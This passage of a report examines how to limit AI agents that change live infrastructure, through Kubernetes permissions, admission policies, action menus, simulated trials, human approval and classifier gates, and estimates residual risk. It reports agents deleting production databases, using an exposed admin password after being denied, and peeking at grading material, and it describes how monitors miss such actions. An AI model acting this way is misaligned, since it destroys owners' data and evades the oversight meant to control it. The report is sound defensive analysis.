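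Roles contain no "deny" rules, so the owner can't grant everything and then subtract deletion. She has to list what the agent may do. An account with two roles can do whatever either one allows. A wildcard that permits every action on every type of object is quicker to write than a list, but it also covers types added to the cluster later.

She can limit some permissions to named objects, so that the production account may update `checkout` and nothing else. Kubernetes can't restrict the creation of most objects by name. It also can't restrict requests to delete a whole collection this way, so the production role should leave out collection deletion.

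Thursday's edit passes this stage, because the agent may update checkout and authorization ignores the new number.

### Rules about the contents

Admission control is the first stage at which the number of copies can affect how a request is handled. Kubernetes' *Explore Validating and Mutating Admission Policies* works through a policy that requires every deployment to have at least two copies, written as `object.spec.replicas >= 2`. The policy has no effect until an administrator binds it to part of the cluster, and the binding determines whether a violation blocks the request, produces a warning or is only recorded in the audit log.

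This policy would reject an edit that left the live checkout with one copy. It doesn't cover processor limits, so Thursday's edit would pass again. The owner could prevent the mistake by adding a policy that the live checkout's limit must be at least 800m. But she would need to know about the evening peak to write that policy, and if she knew, she could also tell the agent about it. The advantage of the policy is that it still applies if she forgets to tell the agent.

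A policy can also compare the old and new versions of an object. A rule against cutting any processor limit by more than 20% in one edit would have stopped Thursday's 60% cut without needing data on peak usage. It would also stop a safe large cut to a program whose limit is ten times what it needs.

The agent could first test its command with a server-side dry run. According to the Kubernetes documentation, this puts a request through every stage except storage and returns the object that the server would have stored. A dry run of Monday's command returns the 403 error, while one of Thursday's returns a valid deployment with a limit of 400m and no warning of the evening peak. A dry run needs the same permission as the real request, so the owner can't let an agent test changes that it isn't allowed to make.

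### Quotas and disruption budgets

A resource quota caps totals for a namespace, such as the number of pods or the sum of their processor limits. It protects the rest of the cluster if an agent requests 600 copies of checkout instead of 6. According to Kubernetes' *Policies*, the server accepts an oversized deployment and then refuses the pods that exceed the quota, so the agent gets a success message even if some pods are refused. A quota would not block Thursday's cut, because the cut lowers the total.

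A different object, the limit range, can set a minimum for each container, which Kubernetes enforces when pods are created. With a minimum of 500m in `shop-prod`, the server would store Thursday's edit but reject every new checkout pod. In a normal rolling update of three copies, the old pods stay until their replacements are ready, so checkout would keep running with its old limit. However, the minimum would also apply to every other container in the namespace, including small ones that need a tenth as much.

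Disruption budgets protect against planned work that takes down too many copies at once. The shop might require that two of its three checkout pods are always available. Maintenance tools move pods off a machine by requesting an eviction, and Kubernetes refuses an eviction that would break the budget. Kubernetes' *Disruptions* notes that deleting a pod or its deployment directly bypasses the budget, and that the budget doesn't limit rolling updates either. A budget would have made no difference to either of the week's mistakes, but it would help if the agent tried to empty two machines at the same time.

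So Thursday's cut can pass every standard gate, because each gate compares the request with rules an administrator wrote earlier, and none estimates whether checkout will keep working.

### Four actions and no others

*ARBITER* (Habibi and Leon-Garcia, 2026) restricts the model much more tightly. The model receives a summary of the problem and selects one of four actions by filling in a form, never writing a command itself. Ordinary software then decides whether to carry out the action.

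| Action | Most that one plan may do |
|---|---|
| Add copies of a program | One copy |
| Change a program's processor allowance | A tenth of a core |
| Move a pod off a busy machine | One pod |
| Go back to an earlier image | No extra capacity |

The form has no option for deletion, so the agent can't issue a command like Monday's. The software also rejects a plan if it is malformed, exceeds a cap or names a target that the administrator has ruled out. Just before acting, it checks the namespace's quota, any maintenance window and how many other repairs are under way. An eviction also has to fit within the disruption budget.

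For the first two actions, the software saves the earlier settings and restores them if pods stop being ready, which is a form of snapshot-and-revert. The other two actions have no such monitor. Readiness is also a weak signal, as in the example of the shop's evening peak.

Habibi and Leon-Garcia tested ARBITER on a live cluster of four machines running Social Network, a demonstration application with about 25 services, usually with five runs per condition. In one experiment they installed one of two faulty images, one that used excessive processor time and one that only added delay. ARBITER restored the good image in all ten runs, about 80 seconds after the fault began. Kubernetes' ordinary autoscaler made five copies of the processor-heavy image and didn't react to the slow one. With the slow image and 400 requests sent per second, the application handled 398 per second under ARBITER and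 183 under the autoscaler.

That is a good result, but a fixed set of rules chose the rollbacks, not a language model. A model made decisions on the live cluster in only one experiment, where users saw a slow front end because of a fault in a service behind it. Anthropic's Sonnet named the right service in all five runs, but this didn't make the service faster. The slowest 1% of requests took at least 4.39 seconds in the median run, compared with 3.12 seconds for the autoscaler, which never touched the faulty service. Habibi and Leon-Garcia attribute the longer delays to the time the model needs to answer, and they treat the experiment as evidence about choosing targets, not about speed.

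They also ran the checks on 78 recorded model outputs. The software allowed 77 and refused one, a request for three extra copies when the cap was one. It rejected all eleven inputs designed to be unacceptable, including a request to delete a namespace.

These results show that the checks block what they are meant to block, but not that every action the form allows is harmless or useful. In one constructed scenario, a pod was slow because another program was taking up too much of its machine's resources. The rule-based planner selected giving the pod more processor time, which was within every cap but wouldn't have solved the problem. Three language models chose to move the pod instead, once the prompt included a proper explanation of that option.

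The experiments don't show how much harm the limits prevented, because no agent ran without them. Every live plan also needed approval, but the test software approved each plan that passed the checks, so the experiments don't show what a human reviewer would have added either.

### A trial in a copy

*Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* compares its system, GuardedAct, with an unrestricted model. GuardedAct also tries to estimate the consequences of a repair before running it. The model proposes several repairs from five types: restarting a service, draining it, shifting traffic, limiting the request rate and restoring an earlier configuration. Software then tests each proposed repair in a simplified copy of the application.

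The copy contains a stand-in for each service. The stand-ins replay the last five minutes of measurements, and the simulator works out how the repair would affect connected services over the next 60 simulated seconds. It counts a service as degraded while its slowest requests take over 50% longer than before or its error rate is more than 5 percentage points higher. The blast radius of a repair *a* is then:

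B(a) = sum over services within three links of the target of (share of traffic × fraction of the time degraded)

Suppose the agent proposes restarting the shop's catalogue. In the simulation, the front page (traffic weight 0.8) is degraded half the time and checkout (traffic weight 0.5) a fifth of the time. The blast radius is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5.

The software combines this with a score *r* for how easy such a repair is to reverse, from 0.10 for a restart to 0.90 for going back to an earlier configuration:

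Confidence = 1 − (B ÷ largest B among the proposed repairs) × (1 − r)

If the confidence is at least 0.6, the repair runs. Otherwise it goes to a person.

Under this formula, a repair can pass just because the model also suggested a worse one. If the worst repair on the list has a blast radius of 1.0, the catalogue restart scores 1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55 and goes to a person. If the worst one has a blast radius of 2.0, the same restart scores about 0.78 and runs automatically, though its effects haven't changed. Going back to an earlier configuration can never score below 0.90, so it always runs, however much damage the simulation predicts. An absolute cap on the blast radius would fix both problems.

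The researchers ran 500 trials, 100 for each of five faults, on the Social Network application:

| Method | Recovered within five minutes | Healthy services harmed | Actions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model acts directly | 64.0% | 25.6% | 0% |
| Fixed repair for each fault, no model | 66.0% | 19.8% | 0% |
| Model chooses from the five types | 78.0% | 14.2% | 0% |
| Same, with the trial and the confidence gate | 87.4% | 5.2% | 35.0% |

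The menu alone accounts for more than half of the reduction in harm, and it takes by far the least work to build. The trial added about eight seconds per action. It is harder to tell how much of the recovery rate is due to the software, because the paper doesn't describe what people did with the third of actions that the software passed on to them.

The copy is also fairly rough. Its stand-ins replay measurements and don't hold customers' carts in memory, so restarting the shop's cart program in the copy would seem to cause only a brief delay. The paper acknowledges that the simulation can't capture everything a live system does and that it needs a complete map of which services depend on which. A repair that looks safe but targets the wrong service can still run automatically. Thursday's cut isn't one of the five types, but adding it to the list wouldn't help much, because five minutes of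 traffic from three in the afternoon don't include the evening peak.

### A person as a gate

When software can't judge a change, a person is usually asked to approve it. AWS's agent, for example, needs an operator's approval for every write. This helps only if the operator looks at each change before approving it.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of the company's coding agent accept 93% of its permission prompts. This rate doesn't show whether users review the prompts carefully unless we also know how many of the commands deserved a refusal. Most commands are harmless. If one in a hundred were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of all commands, while someone who rejected 7% at random would approve 93% and catch only 7% of the dangerous ones.

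Better evidence comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), which puts the approval rate at 97% and describes a study of 1,053 paid professional testers. While each tester worked on a coding task, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, even though it was on the screen. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts, a pattern known as approval fatigue.

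The testers worked in an artificial environment and had nothing of their own to lose. An engineer responsible for a live shop would probably check more carefully, though perhaps not in the middle of the night. Anthropic also published the study to explain why it was replacing most of these prompts. Even so, a production team could catch several times the testers' 13.6% of dangerous commands and still miss most of them.

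People seem to pay more attention to bigger decisions. Users reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude Code presents. Some of those rejections must reflect taste rather than caught mistakes, but the higher rejection rate for plans still suggests that the shop's owner should ask for a few substantial approvals instead of dozens of small ones.

An attentive reviewer can also approve a bad change if the request leaves out a crucial fact. "Lower checkout's limit to 400m; average use is 200m" seems reasonable, but most engineers would refuse if the approval screen also showed last week's peak use of 700m.

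### A second model as a gate

Anthropic's replacement for the prompts is a classifier, a second model that judges a command before it runs. Software enforces the classifier's decision, so the agent can't simply ignore it. But the classifier will sometimes be wrong, whereas a command the agent lacks permission to run is blocked every time.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, so that a persuasive justification can't influence the verdict, and also the results of earlier commands. Anthropic measured three error rates for the first version:

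- It blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees' agents.
- It let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.
- It let through 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data elsewhere.

The second figure is the relevant one for accidental harm. With only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated a loose request as consent. At the shop, it might treat "tidy up the old checkout" as permission to delete the old checkout.

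In the August study, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw, and its block rate didn't fall as sessions got longer. Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. The model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Inside the company, the classifier blocked a command that would have killed processes across roughly two thousand pods.

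Nearly all of this evidence comes from coding, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* lists missing knowledge of the user's environment as one reason the classifier may allow a risky action. Thursday's cut is a fair example, because the owner asked for savings and neither her message nor the command mentions the evening peak.

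### What tight limits cost

A limit that blocks more bad changes usually blocks more good ones as well. The GuardedAct researchers measured this by varying the confidence a repair needs to run without a person:

| Required confidence | Harm | Recovery | Actions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 12% | 94% | 5% |
| 0.55 | Below 4% | 90% | 28% |
| 0.70 | Below 4% | 82% | 50% |
| 0.9 | Below 2% | 65% | 80% |

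The main test, at 0.6, recorded harm to 5.2% of healthy services, so the two sets of figures don't quite agree. Going from the loosest setting to the strictest reduces harm by about ten points and recovery by 29. Between the loosest setting and 0.55, harm falls by at least eight points and recovery by four. Beyond 0.55, harm falls by at most about two more points, while recovery falls by another 25.

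Anthropic faced the same choice. The classifier's quick first pass alone missed 6.6% of the 52 overstepping actions but blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones, which would mean 17 needless interruptions a day for an agent that issues 200 commands. Adding a slower second check of the actions it flags reduces those interruptions to about one a day but raises the share of overstepping actions missed to 17%.

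The standard Kubernetes limits can block repairs too. By default, a disruption budget can delay emptying a machine until the program's pods are healthy. If checkout's pods are crashing because the machine is faulty, they may never become healthy there, and the budget then blocks the move that would fix them. The Kubernetes documentation recommends a setting that lets tools evict unhealthy pods. It also describes a three-machine cluster where a replacement pod has nowhere to go, so maintenance has to stop until an administrator adds a machine.

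ARBITER's caps would slow scaling during a flash sale, when the shop might need to go from three copies of checkout to nine. Each plan can add only one copy, so customers would have to wait while six plans each went through their own checks and approval.

Fixed menus contain the routine repairs, which models already handled well in the R2Act tests, and leave out most of the system-specific ones. Leaving those out prevents many bad attempts, but it also means the agent can't help with the incidents that engineers find hardest. Similarly, enforcing a list like Incident-Arena's would have stopped the off-list changes in 448 failed trials, but it might not have repaired any of the services.

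The owner can make some limits stricter than others. She will almost never want an agent to delete the live orders, so she can forbid that outright and lose very little. On a busy night, though, she may need to exceed a cap on the number of copies, so she can start rules like that in the audit setting, which records violations without blocking them. After a few weeks, and before she starts enforcing the rule, she can count how many of the recorded changes the shop needed.

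## How much risk of unintended change remains?

Suppose the shop's owner has given her agent narrow permissions, a few written rules, checks and backups, and wants to know how many bad changes to expect in a year. Nobody has published a figure she could use directly, but she can estimate a rough range from her own tests.

### Why there is no single rate

Studies of agents count different mistakes and use different denominators, and the highest rate cited here is more than 700 times the lowest. In UnderspecBench, up to 46.3% of an agent's runs included a wrong or excessive change, but many of the requests were deliberately vague. In Incident-Arena, agents changed something off the permitted list in at least 448 of 3,000 trials. OpenAI counted one serious overstep by GPT-6 Astra in about 1,600 replayed coding tasks.

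A single study can make the risk look both low and high. Gao and colleagues had a language model review the commands from 515 of their InfraBench trials for seven kinds of dangerous action. The review flagged 27 of 16,511 commands, and 22 were attempts to look at the grading material. The other five, about one command in 3,300, included deleting a database's live data and switching off a security program on seven machines because one of its profiles was in the way. But 13 of the 18 combinations of agent and model destroyed recovery evidence by opening the damaged SQLite database. The review must have missed most of these cases, since its flags for destructive file operations came from only two combinations. Gao and colleagues warn against treating the flags as a calibrated risk rate.

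The measured risk also depends on what counts as harm. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) gave small open models tasks with hidden hazards on nine data systems. With default settings, the share of trials with permanent loss of protected rows ranged from zero (of 432) on Cassandra to 15% on MySQL and SQLite. In more than half of the trials with a loss, the agent had destroyed only a backup copy of the orders. When the researchers counted only original rows, MySQL's rate fell to 7% and Valkey's was the highest, at 11%.

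Many benchmarks don't check for side effects. Fu and colleagues compared six earlier benchmarks in which agents repair live systems, and judged that only DBA-Bench fully checks for collateral damage, while InfraBench does so on some tasks. On the other four, an agent could pass after changing settings unrelated to the repair.

### Safe repairs of a live database

In *DBA-Bench*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) created 106 faults in PostgreSQL databases that were handling traffic. Human database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of them, compared with 17.9% for the best of eight automated systems. Two of the eight were specialised database agents running GPT-5.5, and the other six ran general-purpose models.

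| All eight automated systems together | Share of 848 runs |
|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 32.7% |
| Database recovered | 19.6% |
| Safe repair | 12.4% |

In most of the failed runs the agent didn't fix the database, so the 17.9% figure doesn't imply an 82.1% chance of damage. The gap between the last two rows is a better guide to harm. If every safe repair also counts as a recovery, about 61 runs (7%) restored the database but broke a safety rule, which is more than a third of all recoveries. The figures don't show how many of the unsuccessful attempts made things worse.

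Each system attempted each fault only once, so the best system's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 26%. This uncertainty barely affects the comparison with the human administrators.

Newer models probably do better. In *DiagDBench*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 454 faults in PostgreSQL and MySQL. An agent running GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 56.24, and most of the others scored below 45. These scores aren't comparable with 17.9%, because they combine the database's recovered performance with a language model's grade for the agent's written report. The model grades the report on four things, including safety, but a report can leave out damage. Zhao and colleagues also selected faults that a reference agent had found difficult, which lowers the scores. DBA-Bench has since grown to 241 cases and added a second database, TiDB, so a new result on it might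 not be comparable with the old one either.

InfraBench covers a wider range of infrastructure. Its best combination, Claude Code with Fable 5, completed 28 of 36 attempts perfectly (77.8%). The average score was higher, at 89.2%, because partial repairs earned credit. The combination achieved a perfect result in at least one of three attempts on 10 of the 12 tasks, but a team running a production system can't keep the best of three attempts.

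### Alerts with nothing behind them

Repair benchmarks nearly always start with a real fault, so they rarely test whether an agent can leave a healthy system alone. ORCA-bench (Gong and colleagues, 2026), which uses recorded data, is an exception. Fu and colleagues report that 195 of its 1,079 tasks contain no fault and that the weakest model tested invented an implausible cause in 40% of its reports.

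False alarms matter more when the agent has write access. Suppose the shop's monitoring raises 500 alerts a year, and 400 of them are brief disturbances that clear up without help. If the agent mistakes a tenth of those 400 for real faults, it will make 40 false diagnoses. A read-only agent would waste some of an engineer's time with each one. An agent with write access may make 40 unnecessary changes, any of which could go wrong.

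These changes are also hard to spot afterwards. The agent restarts a healthy service, finds it healthy, and records a successful repair. If this happens often enough, the team may conclude that the restart works and let the agent do it without approval, as Microsoft and Datadog suggest for fixes that people consistently approve. The owner should therefore test the agent on alerts from times when nothing was wrong, and count any changes it makes in response.

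### The DataTalks.Club deletion

On the night of 26 February 2026, Alexey Grigorev, the founder of DataTalks.Club, was moving another website to Amazon's cloud with Claude Code. He describes what happened in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. The agent was using Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud resources from a written description. Terraform records the resources it manages in a state file, which Grigorev had left on his old computer.

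1. Without the state file, Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as missing and began to build it again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and stopped it.
2. He told the agent to delete only the duplicates.
3. He copied an archive containing the old state file to his new computer, so that the agent could compare the two sets of resources.
4. The agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live DataTalks.Club course platform.
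5. The agent announced that it would run `terraform destroy`, because this would be simpler than deleting resources one at a time. Grigorev thought this sounded logical and let it continue.

The command deleted the platform's servers, its network, a database with two and a half years of coursework, and the automatic snapshots. AWS found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see from his account and restored it after 24 hours. An outage that long would use up 33 months of the web shop's downtime allowance.

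Grigorev had clearly told the agent what to delete, and he was watching. He caught the first mistake but missed the second because he still believed the command covered only the duplicates. He blames himself, and he is partly right, since the agent had advised him to keep the two websites' infrastructure separate and he overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. It is hard to say whether the error was the agent's or his, but anyone comparing the error rates of agents and people would have to count it as one or the other.

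### Amazon's two disputed cases

News coverage often combines two sets of outages at Amazon. The earlier one, a 13-hour interruption in December 2025, affected a tool that helps Amazon's cloud customers track their costs. Reuters, citing the Financial Times, reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon blames user error, specifically a role with misconfigured permissions, and says the event affected only one service in one of its 39 regions. The two accounts are compatible, since an agent can choose a bad action that a misconfigured role allows. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

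The later outages hit Amazon's shopping site in March 2026. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports four high-severity incidents in one week, including a six-hour failure that locked shoppers out of the checkout. Citing the Financial Times, she also reports that an internal document prepared for a meeting listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a longer run of incidents, but that the reference disappeared before the meeting. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. It says that in that one case an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

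If Amazon's account is right, no agent changed anything in the March incidents; a person made the change, so the case doesn't belong in a count of mistakes by agents with write access. It is also unclear how many orders were lost in the AI-related incident. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* reports losses of 120,000 orders on 2 March and a further 6.3 million on 5 March, but Amazon didn't say in its statement which incident involved the tool.

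Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, according to The Decoder. To check this, outsiders would need to know how many changes Amazon's staff make with and without those tools.

### Incidents without a denominator

Every list of incidents has the same problem, because it leaves out the total number of changes agents made. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. That would be about one case per 5,000 changes if agents made a million changes over the same period, or about one per five million if they made a billion.

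Incident lists also leave out a lot, because a needless restart doesn't make the news the way a deleted database does. Some owners may not know that their agent has done damage. Kaya and colleagues found that the agent left no usable account of the damage in at least 20% of the trials where it caused some, usually because it had run out of turns.

The entries can be misleading. The database labels the summary in OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) as AI-generated. The summary states that Grigorev lost the data but doesn't mention that AWS had restored it.

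Individual cases are more useful as evidence of how bad the damage can be. Replit's customer, PocketOS and DataTalks.Club all got their data back, but later victims were less fortunate. In July, Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a production database for a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data. In October, an agent reportedly deleted the final cut of a whole season of a Swedish reality competition (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*).

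### How often people break things

People cause outages too, and an agent may be replacing an engineer who is tired and makes mistakes. In 2003, Oppenheimer, Ganapathi and Patterson studied failures at three large internet services and found that operator error was the largest single cause at two of them. In February 2017, an Amazon engineer mistyped part of a command and removed far more servers than intended from S3, the company's storage service. This took down many websites. Amazon then changed the tool so that it removes servers more slowly and can't go below a safe minimum.

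Like the incident lists, these examples don't give a rate. People made nearly all the changes at the time, so they caused most of the bad ones. The closest figure comes from DORA, a Google research programme that asks software teams how often a deployment causes a failure needing immediate repair. In its 2024 survey, the rate was about 5% for the best-performing group and 40% for the worst, though teams report these figures themselves. Deploying new software is riskier than restarting a pod or adding copies, so the shop's engineers should do considerably better on routine maintenance.

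A fair comparison would give people and agents the same jobs with the same permissions. DBA-Bench comes closest to this, and people did far better in it than models that are now out of date. The number of changes also matters. If an agent makes half as many mistakes per change as an engineer but four times as many changes, it makes twice as many mistakes overall.

### A calculation for the shop

The owner can estimate the remaining risk with a simple formula:

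Expected harmful changes = number of changes × chance of a harmful error × chance that no safeguard stops it

Suppose an engineer at an online shop has an agent that would make 50 changes a week, or 2,600 a year, to the live cluster. She first runs it 300 times on a test cluster with all the safeguards on and sees no harmful change. At the 95% confidence level, the true rate of harmful changes could still be nearly 1%, or about 26 a year. If the rate were 1%, the chance of 300 clean trials in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

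| Trials, none harmful | Highest rate still plausible | Harmful changes per year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 247 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 26 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2.6 |
| 7,800 | 0.04% | 1 |

Dividing three by the number of clean trials gives a rough upper limit on the rate of harmful changes. The real rate may be much lower, but the owner would need about 7,800 clean trials to be reasonably confident of no more than one harmful change a year on average. At the price and speed that Odmark and colleagues reported for their runs, those trials would cost $3,900 to $7,800 and take about 27 days on a single test cluster.

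Since the safeguards were on during the trials, the result already includes the last two factors in the formula, and multiplying by the safeguards' success rate would count them twice. The trials also have to resemble the real work, on a test cluster with realistic traffic. Three hundred restarts without an unintended change are very little evidence that the agent can safely change a database. After any major change to the model, the prompt or the cluster, the old trials are a weaker guide to the risk.

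### Safeguards that miss the same mistakes

Multiplying the safeguards' failure rates together gives a much lower figure, but this is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. Suppose that, without safeguards, 2% of the agent's changes would be harmful, which is 52 a year. If a second model and a human reviewer each miss 20% of harmful changes, independently of each other, then 4% get past both, or about two a year.

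Now suppose a tenth of the bad changes depend on a fact that none of the safeguards can see. Each safeguard still misses 20% overall, but the totals are very different:

| Number of safeguards | Harmful changes per year if misses are independent | If a tenth are invisible to every safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 5.8 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 5.3 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 5.2 |

Adding more safeguards of the same kind after the second barely reduces the risk, because they can all miss the same mistake. For example, when the checkout's processor limit is cut, the reviewer, the second model and an afternoon check can all overlook the evening peak.

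Using models from different companies doesn't necessarily solve this. Gao and colleagues tested models from nine developers, and each of the 18 combinations of agent and model failed at least once to clean up after a repair. In the task based on the university computing centre, the agent was supposed to close the incident record after fixing the fault, but only 1 of 54 cleanup checks passed. A second agent reviewing the first one's work might well overlook the record too. At DataTalks.Club, the human reviewer made the same mistaken assumption as the agent, partly because he relied on its account of what it was deleting.

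One safeguard can also weaken another. In *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026), an anonymous Amazon engineer says that people rely on AI so much that they essentially stop reviewing the code. The owner may likewise read approval requests less carefully once she knows a second model has already checked them.

Average rates can hide this kind of dependence. In the database study, Kaya and colleagues restricted the agents' permissions but left an administrator's password in one of the tables. The agents used it in only 24 of 4,032 trials (0.6%), usually after the database had denied a request. But one model, Qwen3.5-9B, used the password in 20 of the 70 trials in which it saw it (29%). The higher rate is the relevant one for a team that runs that model on a database with an exposed password.

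The owner can measure combined protection better by sending the same set of known bad changes through every safeguard and counting how many get past all of them. If 11 out of 100 do, the owner should use 11% in the formula, regardless of the individual rates. Choosing safeguards that depend on different information also helps. A setting that blocks deletion of the orders database works even if the agent, the second model and the reviewer all mistake that database for the staging copy.

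### Losses that don't average out

The formula counts a three-minute outage as one harmful change, and the permanent loss of every order as one too. The owner could weight each change by the damage it does, but an average is a poor guide when a single loss could put the shop out of business.

Suppose any given change has a 1 in 100,000 chance of destroying the orders and all their backups. With 2,600 changes a year, the chance of losing them is about 2.6% a year, or 23% over ten years. If the loss would cost $500,000, the expected loss averages $13,000 a year, which might be less than the agent saves. But the owner would bear the $500,000 loss all at once, and it might put her out of business.

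Testing can't realistically rule out a small risk of data loss, because showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 trials without a loss. It is much more practical to withhold permission to delete and to keep a backup in an account for which the agent has no credentials, so that a loss is impossible or at least recoverable.

There is good evidence that ordinary backups work when the agent can't reach them. Kaya and colleagues ran 22 kinds of scripted mistake against four relational databases, wherever each kind applied. They recovered every protected row using the minimum backup that each vendor documents. However, an administrator account created by one of the mistakes survived the restoration on MySQL and MariaDB.

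The backup also has to work when it is needed. Before the deletion, Grigorev had daily snapshots but had never fully tested restoring one, and they disappeared along with the database. He now keeps copies that Terraform doesn't manage. Every night, an automated job restores the latest backup to a new database and runs a query to confirm that the backup is usable.
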